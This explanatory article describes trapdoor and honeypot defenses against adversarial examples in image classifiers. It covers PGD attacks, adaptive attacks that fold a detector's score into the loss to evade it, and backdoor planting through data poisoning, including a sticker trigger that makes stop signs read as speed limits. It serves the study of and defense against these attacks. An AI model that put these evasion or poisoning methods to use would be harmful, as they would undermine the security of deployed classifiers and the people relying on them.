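# Trapdoor and Honeypot Defenses Against Adversarial Examples

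## What is a trapdoor defense, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A trapdoor defense is meant to protect a neural network against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify them. The network's owner deliberately trains a weakness into it, expecting an attacker's search for an adversarial example to end there, and runs a detector that recognizes the inputs such a search produces. Shan, Willson and colleagues (2019) proposed the idea in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* and published a revised version at a computer security conference in 2020. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) showed how to evade the basic version.

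### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for every label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. Training fits the classifier to examples by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how to adjust the classifier's weights so that the loss falls.

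A gradient attack applies the same calculation to the picture. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss depends on each pixel value, and changes the pixels. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the attacker raises the loss on the true label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, say "speed limit" for a stop sign, and lowers the loss on that label. Targeted attacks are harder. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, who later evaded the trapdoor defense a second time, put the difference at roughly an order of magnitude in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). The distinction matters because the owner plants each trapdoor for a particular label.

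The attacker's change to the image needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace the picture with a different one. This limit is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε. It most commonly caps the change to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

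The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as an attack relying on gradients alone can be. One step of a targeted attack looks like this:

x′ₖ₊₁ = clip( x′ₖ − α · sign( ∇L(x′ₖ, t) ) )

Here x′ₖ is the picture after k steps, t is the target label, L is the loss on that label, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each pixel value moves up or down by exactly α. The clip function is the projection that gives the method its name. It moves any pixel value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit after four steps, and a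 fifth step changes nothing. For an untargeted attack, the minus sign becomes a plus and the true label replaces t.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each run started from a different random point inside the budget. The runs ended far apart but at very similar values of the loss. So a single picture has a great many adversarial versions, most of them about equally good for the attacker, and anyone who hopes to steer attackers toward one kind has to account for all the others.

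The most direct remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. This makes the network more robust but less accurate on normal images. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. Nine years later, the most robust CIFAR-10 model listed by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reaches 75.28% under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It classifies 93.6% of normal images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Shan and colleagues dismissed adversarial training, arguing that nobody can enumerate every possible attack in advance. That looks too harsh in hindsight, since Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counted it as the only empirical defense to have lasted. Still, Zhang,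 Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled current commercial models with plain PGD attacks computed on publicly available models, and described the robustness of machine vision as still largely unsolved.

### Detectors, and why they had a poor record

Detection is a weaker requirement than robust classification, because an adversarial example can still fool the classifier as long as another component notices it. Tramèr formally treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". Such a system is robust on a given picture if it labels the unaltered picture correctly and, for every altered version within the budget, either gives the right label or rejects. The condition on the unaltered picture rules out a detector that rejects everything.

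A detector scores each input and rejects those whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that it flags, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate that goes with it. Suppose a service handles 10,000 pictures a day and ten of them are adversarial. At a false positive rate of 5%, a level that many papers on detection use, the detector rejects about 500 normal pictures to catch at most ten adversarial ones.

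To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give adversarial inputs lower scores than normal ones, which happens when an attacker has optimized against the score. Because the AUC averages over thresholds that no one would use, it can be fairly high even when the detector fails at the low false positive rates a real service needs.

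By 2019 detection did not look promising. Two years earlier Carlini and David Wagner had published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which they bypassed ten detection methods. What made the difference was the choice of objective. An attacker who knows the detector can put its score into the attack, and Bryniarski and colleagues trace the usual way of doing so to that 2017 work:

joint loss = L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

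The term L(x′, t) is the loss on the target label, as before, g(x′) is the detector's score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the detector. The attacker then runs gradient descent on the sum. If λ is too small, the detector catches the resulting input, and if λ is too large, the classifier still labels it correctly. An attack like this, built with knowledge of the defense it faces, is called an adaptive attack. A detector that performs very well against attacks that ignore it can still fail badly against an adaptive one, so good results against non-adaptive attacks are weak evidence that a detector will withstand adaptive ones.

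Tramèr later found a reason to think that this record was no accident. Anyone can turn a detector that withstands every attack within a budget ε into an ordinary classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. If the detector accepts an input, the new classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for a picture that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because the original picture lies within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. The resulting label is correct, because any picture the search finds lies within ε of the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance. The search is far too slow for practical use, but the argument helps check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them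 implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers knew how to build.

### Backdoors and honeypots

Shan and colleagues based their defense on a technique from another kind of attack, the backdoor. A backdoor is a behavior trained into a model so that any input carrying a chosen pattern, the trigger, gets a chosen label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that backdoors are easy to create. They copied a random portion of the MNIST training images, added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted, added them to the training data and retrained the network. This is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the training examples and the model is then trained as usual.

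The network learned both tasks. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. On normal digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. On digits with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. They did the same with traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers, and the network classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

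In the traffic-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer of the network that became active only when the trigger was present. The backdoor thus changed the network's internal activations as well as its output. This matters for trapdoors because someone who knows the trigger can record the activations it produces.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, although both lead a model to give a wrong label. An attacker usually computes an adversarial perturbation for each input after training, and which perturbations work depends on the model. With a backdoor, the attacker freely chooses a trigger in advance, and the same trigger then works on any input. Backdoors also differ from older data poisoning attacks, which reduce a model's accuracy across the board, making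 the attack noticeable.

Trapdoor defenses also borrow the idea of a honeypot from network security. Specialists usually quote Lance Spitzner's definition of a honeypot as a part of a computer system that is valuable to its owner because intruders misuse it. A typical one is a server that holds nothing important but looks worth breaking into. Since it has no legitimate purpose, all activity on it counts as anomalous, so the defender avoids the hard work of telling attackers from ordinary users. *Intrusion Detection System Using Advanced Honeypots* (2009) gives this as the main attraction. *Enabling an Anatomic View to Investigate Honeypot Systems* (2017) uses the term only for a decoy combined with a security program that monitors it, preferably without the intruder's knowledge.

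### The proposal

Some earlier defenses tried to patch a model's weak points and others tried to make them hard to find, but attackers got around nearly all of them. So Shan and colleagues proposed giving attackers a weakness that is easy to find, then detecting attacks that use it. This weakness, called a trapdoor, is a backdoor planted by the model's owner. The detector compares the internal activations an input produces with those the trapdoor is known to produce, and flags the input if the two are close.

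Like a network honeypot, the defense consists of a decoy and a program that watches it. But a network honeypot is separate from the machines that do real work, and nobody has a legitimate reason to visit it, whereas a trapdoor sits inside the working classifier, which also handles normal pictures. The defender must therefore use a score and a threshold to separate suspicious inputs from innocent ones, which produces false positives. The trapdoor also leaves the model's existing weaknesses in place. The defense works only if attacks end up at the trapdoor rather than at the other adversarial examples around a picture, and if what they produce there stays recognizable when the attacker tries to hide it.

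The basic assumption in the 2020 version is that the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients, but has neither the detector nor the training data. Withholding these helps the defender, because the training data contain images with the trapdoor pattern, and an attacker without the detector cannot simply include the detector's score in a joint loss. The 2019 version instead gave the attacker the training data but allowed very few queries to the protected system, to prevent the attacker from mapping the trapdoors by submitting adversarial examples and seeing which ones it rejected.

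Shan and colleagues distinguish three attackers. The static attacker does not know that the model contains trapdoors and attacks it like any other. The skilled attacker knows that there are trapdoors but not what they look like. The oracle attacker knows the trapdoors' exact shape, position and intensity, along with the full activation pattern the detector uses for comparison.

Only the oracle attacker comes close to the usual standard for testing detectors. Bryniarski and colleagues, following earlier work, give the attacker direct access to both the classifier and the detector, because a defense that depends on a secret fails once the secret leaks or someone reconstructs it. Carlini read Shan and colleagues as claiming that their defense would hold against an attacker who has the model but lacks the recorded activation pattern, and also against one who has everything.

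## How is a trapdoor built into a classifier and detected?

Unlike the static and skilled attackers, the oracle attacker knows a faint patch of pixels and a list of activations that the owner has recorded inside the network. The owner prepares both before deploying the model. Shan and colleagues first describe the procedure for a single label. Suppose the owner of a traffic-sign classifier wants to protect the label "speed limit" by catching anyone who alters other signs so that the classifier gives them that label.

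### The pattern

A trapdoor, written Δ, has three ingredients: a mask, a pattern δ and a mask ratio κ. The mask has one entry, m, for every pixel value in the picture. Outside the patch m is 0, and inside it m equals κ, which Shan and colleagues set to 0.1. The pattern contains the values to blend in, in their case random noise. For a single protected label the patch is a square of 6×6 pixels in the bottom right corner. To add the trapdoor to a picture x, the owner computes for every pixel value

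x + Δ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

The plus sign on the left is shorthand for a blend. A pixel keeps its original value where m is 0, and becomes 90% image and 10% pattern where m is 0.1. The patch is so faint that Shan and colleagues raised the mask ratio to 1 in their illustrations to make it stand out.

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for backdoor triggers in general, but with a mask of zeros and ones. A trigger with such a mask replaces the pixels it covers, as the bright pixel on the MNIST digits did.

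If a pixel value is 100 and the corresponding pattern value is 255, the new value is 0.9 · 100 + 0.1 · 255 = 115.5, a change of 15.5. The change is a tenth of the difference between pattern and picture, so it cannot exceed 25.5. Shan and colleagues ran their PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 8, which lets an attacker raise the value of 100 to 108 at most. The attacker therefore cannot copy the trapdoor exactly there, or anywhere else that picture and pattern differ by more than 80.

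Such an attacker can therefore only imitate the trapdoor's effect on the features, by changing other pixels until the inner activations resemble those that the patch produces. This is an inference from the formula and the attack settings, not an experimental result. The attacker's budget leaves plenty of room for these changes. In a 32×32 color picture, the 6×6 patch covers 108 of the 3,072 pixel values. Changing each of those 108 values by 15.5 would add up to about 1,700, while a budget of 8 per value allows about 24,600 across the whole picture. The attacker still can't reproduce the patch itself, because its changes are too concentrated for this kind of budget.

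### Training

The owner poisons the training set as Gu and colleagues did for their backdoors, adding copies of randomly chosen pictures that carry the faint pattern and the label "speed limit". The training then has two aims, and the loss has a term for each:

training loss = L(x, y) + λ · L(x + Δ, t)

Here L(x, y) is the loss of the normal picture x on its true label y, and L(x + Δ, t) is the loss on the protected label t when the trapdoor Δ is added to x. The factor λ sets how much the second loss counts and is unrelated to the λ in an attacker's joint loss. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the sum small over all pictures whose true label is not t, since a real speed-limit sign doesn't need to be redirected to t.

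If the owner trains on the mixed set in the usual way, λ is effectively the number of trapdoored pictures per normal one, which Shan and colleagues call the injection ratio. They used 0.1 for most of their models. On GTSRB, which has 35,288 training photographs of German traffic signs, that means about 3,500 trapdoored copies for a protected label. When the ratio fell below about 0.03, or about 1,060 copies, the network failed to learn the trapdoor and detection failed too.

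That is a lot of poisoned data by the standards of backdoor attacks. Li and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition in which 50 altered pictures among 600,000 were enough to make a pair of glasses work as a trigger. They also report that networks have trouble memorizing small, nearly invisible patterns, so an attacker who wants a hidden trigger needs access to a large part of the training data. The trapdoor may need so many examples because it is faint. This is hardly an obstacle for the owner, who controls the whole training set and doesn't need to hide the altered data from anyone.

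To check whether the training worked, the owner measures the model's accuracy on normal pictures, which should match that of a model without trapdoors. The owner also measures the trapdoor success rate, the share of pictures carrying the pattern that the model assigns to the protected label. Neither measurement shows whether attacks will end up at the trapdoor.

### Signature, comparison and threshold

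After training, the owner records what the trapdoor does inside the network. For any input x, the feature vector g(x) lists the activations of a chosen inner layer. The owner adds the pattern to many sample pictures, computes the feature vector of each and takes the average:

S = average of g(x + Δ) over pictures x that the model does not already label t

This average is the trapdoor signature. If the layer had only three neurons, and three trapdoored pictures gave the feature vectors (2, 4, 0), (3, 5, 0) and (4, 3, 0), the signature would be (3, 4, 0). Averaging over many pictures cancels much of what is specific to each one and keeps what the pattern contributes to all of them. The average excludes pictures that already have the label t, because their activations would mix the features of real speed-limit signs into the signature.

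When the model is in use, the detector compares each input's feature vector with the signature by cosine similarity:

cos(g(x), S) = (g(x) · S) / (‖g(x)‖ · ‖S‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. If the similarity exceeds a threshold φ, the detector flags the input as adversarial.

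For example, the signature (3, 4, 0) has length 5. A normal picture with the feature vector (4, 0, 3), also of length 5, has a dot product of 12 with the signature, so their cosine similarity is 12/25 = 0.48. An attacked picture with the feature vector (6, 8, 1), of length about 10.05, has a dot product of 50 with the signature, so their similarity is about 0.995. Any threshold between 0.48 and 0.995 separates the two pictures.

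The attacked vector is about twice as long as the signature, but cosine similarity ignores length and compares only direction. Straight-line distance would not separate the attacked vector from the normal one in this example, because both are √26, or about 5.1, from the signature. Shan and colleagues mention straight-line distance as a possible alternative to cosine similarity and leave the best choice of measure to future work.

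To set the threshold, the owner starts from a false positive rate that the service can tolerate. The owner computes the similarity for a collection of pictures known to be normal, ranks the results, and puts φ at the k-th percentile, where

false positive rate = 1 − k/100

For a false positive rate of 5%, k is 95. With 1,000 normal pictures, the threshold lies just above the 950th-lowest similarity, and the detector flags the 50 pictures above it. The owner needs no adversarial examples for this step, but it fixes only the false positive rate. The number of attacks that exceed the threshold depends on how closely they resemble the trapdoor, which the owner cannot control once the model is trained.

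### A trapdoor for every label

A trapdoor for "speed limit" offers nothing to an attacker who wants the classifier to output "yield". To cover every target, the owner plants a separate trapdoor for each label, and the second part of the training loss becomes a sum:

training loss = L(x, y) + λ · Σ L(x + Δₜ, t), summed over all labels t other than y

Each trapdoor Δₜ has its own signature Sₜ and threshold φₜ. The classifier first assigns the input a label, and the detector then compares the input's features with the signature for that label alone. This keeps false positives from accumulating across labels. If the detector compared every input with all the signatures in a ten-label model, each with a 5% false positive rate, it would flag about 40% of normal pictures, assuming the errors were independent.

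Because the model labels a picture before the detector checks it, only pictures labeled "speed limit" are compared with the speed-limit signature. Most of the normal pictures in that group show real speed-limit signs, so the detector has to distinguish pictures that got the label through the features of a real sign from those that got it through the trapdoor. An owner who wants the chosen false positive rate to hold for each label should therefore calibrate that label's threshold on normal pictures to which the model gives that label.

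The signatures must also differ from one another. Shan and colleagues tried to ensure this by giving each label a different pattern of five 3×3-pixel squares. They placed the squares at random and drew the values in each square from a distribution they chose separately for each trapdoor. On a 32×32 picture, the squares cover at most 45 of the 1,024 pixels.

Shan and colleagues argue that a network has room for many trapdoors, because networks can learn many thousands of such mappings and leave a large share of their neurons unused in normal classification. Their largest test used YouTube Face, a collection of video images of 1,283 people. With a trapdoor for each person, every trapdoor still had a success rate of at least 97%. However, they suspected that some trapdoors interfered with each other in the feature space, and suggested searching for patterns that interfere less instead of drawing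 them at random.

The 2020 version reports these costs for models with a trapdoor for every label:

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | unchanged |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | unchanged |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 30 instead of 20 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 30 instead of 20 |

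Shan and colleagues put the extra training time at no more than 50%. This is right if each epoch, or pass through the training data, takes as long as before, but an epoch may take longer when trapdoored copies enlarge the training set.

They call the effect on normal classification negligible, and the loss of accuracy, one percentage point or less, is small compared with the usual loss from adversarial training. But the error rate doubles on YouTube Face, from 0.6% to 1.2%, and rises from 0.8% to 1.4% on MNIST. The detector disrupts a working service more than the trapdoors do, because at a false positive rate of 5% it rejects many more normal pictures than the trapdoors cause the classifier to get wrong.

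### Which layer, and how many neurons

The procedure doesn't specify which activations make up the feature vector. By default, Shan and colleagues use those right before the softmax layer, the final step that turns the network's scores into probabilities. Bryniarski and colleagues take these activations to be the scores themselves, one per label, which gives ten numbers for CIFAR-10. But Shan and colleagues describe the softmax in their traffic-sign network as part of the last layer, which has 43 neurons, so "right before the softmax layer" could instead mean the 512 outputs of the preceding layer.

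The choice of layer made little difference to detection, except that the first two layers gave weaker results. Shan and colleagues computed signatures at different layers of the traffic-sign network, which has six convolutional layers (these apply the same small filters at every position in the picture) followed by two fully connected ones. They tested each signature against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Every layer after the second gave a detection rate above 96% at a false positive rate of 5%. This is probably because the earliest layers respond to small local details, so an attack that changes different pixels from the trapdoor's leaves a different trace there. Later layers combine these details into features that determine the label, and there the traces of the attack and the trapdoor can look alike.

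The detector can also work from a sample of neurons instead of a whole layer. Shan and colleagues drew neurons at random from the later layers and found that about 900 were enough to keep the detection rate above 96%. The third convolutional layer alone has roughly 9,000 to 16,000 activations, depending on how the network handles the edges of the image. The researchers found the same pattern in their other models, including the one for CIFAR-10.

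The three-neuron example shows how a partial signature can work. The detector has to leave out the same neurons from the signature and from the input:

| Neurons compared | Similarity of normal input | Similarity of attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.48 | 0.995 |
| first and second | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| first and third | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| second and third | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The attacked input stays close to the signature whichever neuron is left out, because it resembles the trapdoor in all of them. The normal input's similarity to the signature varies a lot, so the owner should compute a new threshold for each selection of neurons.

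The owner can thus derive many different signatures from one trapdoored model and switch between them without retraining. Shan and colleagues later relied on this when they tried to repair the defense with randomized signatures. Their published code, which covers only MNIST and CIFAR-10, includes a setting that makes the detector compare a random fraction of the neurons.

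## Why would an attack fall into the trapdoor?

These signatures can detect an attack only if it resembles the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting this resemblance, along with two theorems. The argument is plausible but incomplete, and the theorems don't complete it.

### The shape of the loss

An attacker might want a network to give a picture x of a stop sign the label "speed limit", written t. The attacker's loss L(x′, t) is like a landscape in which each altered picture x′ is a location and its loss is the height there. A targeted gradient attack starts at or near x and goes downhill in small steps. In an ordinary network, it ends in one of the natural dips, which are adversarial examples that nobody planned.

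The owner's training loss contains the term L(x + Δ, t), which is the attacker's own objective evaluated at the picture with the trapdoor added. Training makes this term small for nearly every picture. Shan and colleagues expect this to create a wide new valley in the attacker's loss that an optimizer finds more easily than the naturally occurring ones. They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical curve and did not measure the actual loss curve.

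The argument works only if the valley is wide. An attacker with a budget of 8 often can't reach x + Δ, so the valley must extend to pictures within the budget. It must also slope down all the way from x, because a gradient only describes the immediate surroundings. If the network responded only to a nearly complete patch, the trapdoor would leave the landscape around x unchanged, and the gradient there would not point toward it.

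Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found a gradual slope of this kind inside a network. They trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, to have a backdoor triggered by a white 3×3-pixel patch. They then measured the average change that the patch causes in the network's features, which they call the backdoor direction, and moved the feature vectors of 100 normal CIFAR-10 pictures along it. The average probability of the backdoor's target label rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% after 60% of the distance and nearly 100% at the end. An attack can therefore make the target label much more likely by imitating only part of the trigger's effect.

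Abad and colleagues also argue that many different pixel patterns can produce the same shift in features, because the network compresses a huge space of pictures into a much smaller space of features. This helps the trapdoor, since an attacker who can't copy the patch might still produce the same features. But in this experiment the researchers changed the features directly. A real attacker changes pixels, and following the gradient with respect to the pixels may not lead to the trapdoor's features.

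### The two theorems

Shan and colleagues begin by defining how well a trapdoor works. Let F(x) be the label that the classifier gives to x. A trapdoor Δ is μ-effective if, for every picture x that the classifier doesn't already label t,

Pr( F(x + Δ) = t ) ≥ 1 − μ

A trapdoor with a success rate of 97% has μ = 0.03. Similarly, if A(x) is the altered picture that an attack produces from x, the attack is ν-effective when it changes the label to t with a probability of at least 1 − ν.

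**Theorem 1.** Suppose that the trapdoor is μ-effective, and that the features of the attacked picture resemble those of the trapdoored picture:

cos( g(A(x)), g(x + Δ) ) ≥ σ, with σ close to 1

If an attack imitates the trapdoor's features, it is μ-effective too, meaning that it succeeds at least as often as the trapdoor is guaranteed to.

Theorem 1 requires a trapdoor that works on every possible picture. In practice, the owner trains it on one collection of pictures and the attacker starts from another. Shan and colleagues measure the difference between the two collections by the total variation distance,

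TV = max over C of | P_trap(C) − P_attack(C) |

where C is any property a picture might have, and the two terms are the shares of the owner's and the attacker's pictures that have it. If 10% of the owner's pictures show signs at night and 15% of the attacker's do, the distance is at least 0.05. It may be larger, because some other property may differ more.

**Theorem 2.** If the trapdoor is μ-effective on the owner's pictures, the total variation distance is at most ρ, and the attack again imitates the trapdoor's features, then the attack is (μ + ρ)-effective on the attacker's pictures.

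With μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time. Shan and colleagues conclude that a larger and more varied set of trapdoored training pictures makes the shortcut stronger.

Their proof of Theorem 1 works with gradients. They start from the trapdoor's effectiveness and infer that the direction from x toward x + Δ becomes the main gradient toward the label t. Because the last layer is a linear function of the features, they consider only how the features change, and restate the trapdoor's effectiveness as

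Pr( ∂[ ln g(x) − ln g(x + Δ) ] / ∂x ≥ η ) ≥ 1 − μ

where η is the gradient needed to reach t. Next, they use the assumed similarity to write g(A(x)) = g(x + Δ) + γ, where γ is small and does not depend on x. A constant disappears when one takes the derivative, and adding a small γ to the denominator barely changes it. They can therefore put g(A(x)) in place of g(x + Δ), and the inequality holds for the attack as well. For Theorem 2, they repeat these steps on the owner's pictures and then switch to the attacker's. No event differs in probability by more than ρ between the two collections, so the guarantee drops by at most ρ.

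These steps are looser than one would expect of a proof. A cosine similarity near 1 does not make γ small. For example, the vectors (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) have a similarity of exactly 1 but are 5 apart. γ also need not be the same for all pictures, since the attacker computes a new perturbation for each one. The first inference is a more serious problem, because a high success rate shows which label the classifier gives at x + Δ but doesn't determine the slope near x, which the landscape argument needed to establish.

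The conclusion of Theorem 1 hardly depends on gradients. The classifier computes the label from the features, so an attacked picture with nearly the same features as a trapdoored one will normally get the same label. The argument holds as long as the remaining difference in features is too small to change the label, but the result is modest.

### What detection needs

The theorems show that an attack that resembles the trapdoor succeeds. The detector relies on the converse, that every successful attack resembles the trapdoor. Suppose an attacker alters the stop sign so that its features look like those of a real speed-limit sign. This attack would succeed without resembling the trapdoor, so the detector would have no basis for flagging it. Neither theorem rules this out.

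Right after Theorem 1, Shan and colleagues write that the adversarial input will display the trapdoor's pattern, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it. Elsewhere they are more careful, calling the trapdoor a sufficient but not necessary condition for a successful attack and acknowledging that their analysis does not prove that attackers will always follow trapdoors. Because nobody knows how to generate all of a network's adversarial examples, they turn to experiments, in which at least 94% of the adversarial examples from six standard attacks followed the trapdoors. They infer that once a shortcut exists nearby, any adversarial perturbation will very probably take it, but none of the six attacks tried to avoid the trapdoor.

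An attack can still avoid the trapdoor because neither of the two terms in the owner's training loss raises the loss on t at other points near x where it was already low. Adversarial training does target such points, but planting a trapdoor adds a new low-loss region and doesn't necessarily remove the old ones. Any region where the classifier outputs t is enough for the attacker, even if its loss isn't the lowest.

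Shan and colleagues' attacks suggest that an attacker already had plenty of ways to reach the target labels before anyone planted a trapdoor. With the detector switched off, nearly all of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the trapdoored models, and about as often against the original models.

Shan and colleagues computed adversarial examples on the original models and tried them on the trapdoored versions, where at most 3% produced the intended label. They conclude that planting the trapdoor changes the network so much that attacks on the original are useless against it. But the result only shows that those examples stopped working. Retraining may have moved the natural dips without removing them, and targeted adversarial examples often fail to transfer between separately trained networks even when neither has a trapdoor. Shan and colleagues don't report how often their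 examples transfer between networks without trapdoors. In any case, Carlini soon produced adversarial examples within the original budget that the basic detector scored as less suspicious than normal pictures.

### Do backdoors redirect attacks?

A backdoor may still attract many attacks even if it can't attract all of them. Researchers trying to find or remove malicious backdoors have measured this independently. They mostly planted a backdoor for a single label, ran untargeted attacks on normal pictures, and recorded which wrong labels the model predicted.

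Some early evidence supported the idea that attacks fall into the trapdoor. *AEVA* (2021) analyzes two simple kinds of model mathematically, linear and kernel classifiers, and shows that with enough backdoored training examples, most of the adversarial perturbation falls inside the area the trigger covers.

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. On clean networks, the resulting labels were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 11% each. On networks with a backdoor, more than 40% of the adversarial examples got the backdoor's target label. Mu and colleagues also measured the distance between the features of adversarial examples and those of pictures with the trigger. For WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the picture, this distance was 67% smaller for adversarial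 examples from a backdoored network than for those from a clean one. It was about 40% smaller for Blend, which mixes a faint fixed image into the whole picture, and 29% smaller for a trigger that varies from picture to picture.

These distances should be interpreted with some caution because Mu and colleagues took the features from just before the final layer, where pictures with the same label tend to have similar features whatever produced that label. Many of their adversarial examples had the same label as the triggered pictures, so some of the closeness would have appeared even if the attacks had not used the backdoor.

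They also prove a theorem for linear classifiers, which bounds from below the cosine between the adversarial perturbation and the trigger. They read it as showing that the two are very similar. But even under the most favorable conditions, the bound only approaches

(√2 − 1) / √( (√2 − 1)² + 1 ) ≈ 0.38

A cosine of 0.38 corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees. The perturbation must point partly toward the trigger, but the theorem allows most of it to point elsewhere.

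Abad and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar experiment. They too ran untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 on backdoored ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, but the target label was among the least common outcomes. For WaNet, it appeared only about 1% of the time. They explain that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary between classes, and that for most images the backdoor isn't nearest.

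Differences in training may account for part of the disagreement. Abad and colleagues' WaNet trigger worked on only 60% of pictures. Mu and colleagues, who also adjusted the attack settings to each backdoor, got theirs to work on more than 99%. But Abad and colleagues' white patch worked on 97% of pictures, and it did not attract untargeted attacks either.

Trapdoors are meant for targeted attacks, where the attacker has already chosen the protected label. Abad and colleagues' results are more favorable to the defense in this setting. Targeted PGD reached the backdoor's label on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of their four triggers. As they point out, this doesn't show that the attack used the backdoor, since it could also turn a cat into a dog through ordinary dog features. So they compared plain PGD with an attack whose objective also rewards movement along the backdoor direction.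 The extra term increased alignment with the backdoor in every setting, so plain PGD had not followed the backdoor as closely as it could have. Still, they judge the two attacks' alignment similar enough to conclude that both reach the backdoor region.

### The type of trigger matters

The most detailed measurements come from *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026). A vision transformer divides a picture into small squares and combines information from them over many layers. Karayalçin and colleagues took publicly available transformers with known backdoors and calculated each trigger's backdoor direction at every layer. They then ran untargeted PGD on 3,200 normal pictures per network, with a budget of 8/255, and compared the resulting change in activations with the change the trigger causes.

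The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, for networks trained on data that was 10% poisoned. If the attack produced every wrong label equally often, about 32 of the 3,200 pictures would get the target label. The cosines are averages over the pictures that got the target label.

| Trigger | Pictures given the target label | Cosine with backdoor direction, middle layer | Cosine with backdoor direction, last measured layer |
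|---|---|---|---|
| BPP (reduced color depth) | 1,327 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 128 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| BadNet (visible patch) | 243 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| TrojanNN (visible patch) | 22 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Blended (fixed image mixed into the whole picture) | 7 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The attacks that reached the target label clearly used the backdoor for BPP and WaNet, but mostly did not for the patches and the blended image. Attacks reached BadNet's target label more than seven times as often as chance would predict, yet in the network's middle layers they had almost nothing in common with the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of the similarity in the last layers to the shared label. The trapdoor detector uses activations from these late layers by default, which is another reason to calibrate each threshold on normal pictures with the same label.

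Their explanation is that PGD is limited to changes too small to see, so it can exploit a trigger made of such changes but can't reproduce a visible patch. This fits most of the results, but the pattern is not reliable. SSBA, an invisible trigger that differs from picture to picture, attracted 2 of 3,200 pictures on CIFAR-100 and 2,224 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. Poisoning 5% of the Tiny ImageNet training data instead of 10% reduced that number to 123. On CIFAR-10, WaNet attracted 1,203 pictures, more than any other trigger at 10% poisoning, but the average cosine in the last measured layer was 0.23. So even when a backdoor attracts many attacks, they may not look like the trigger inside the network.

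Karayalçin and colleagues also ran the attack in the other direction, starting from pictures that already carried the trigger. On CIFAR-100, the attack returned roughly 20% to 50% of these to their original label. In the later layers, the change pointed strongly against the backdoor direction, including for patches. A gradient attack can evidently find a patch backdoor that is already active, but it often doesn't find one when it starts from a normal picture. This would be expected if the loss near x changes little in the direction of the trigger.

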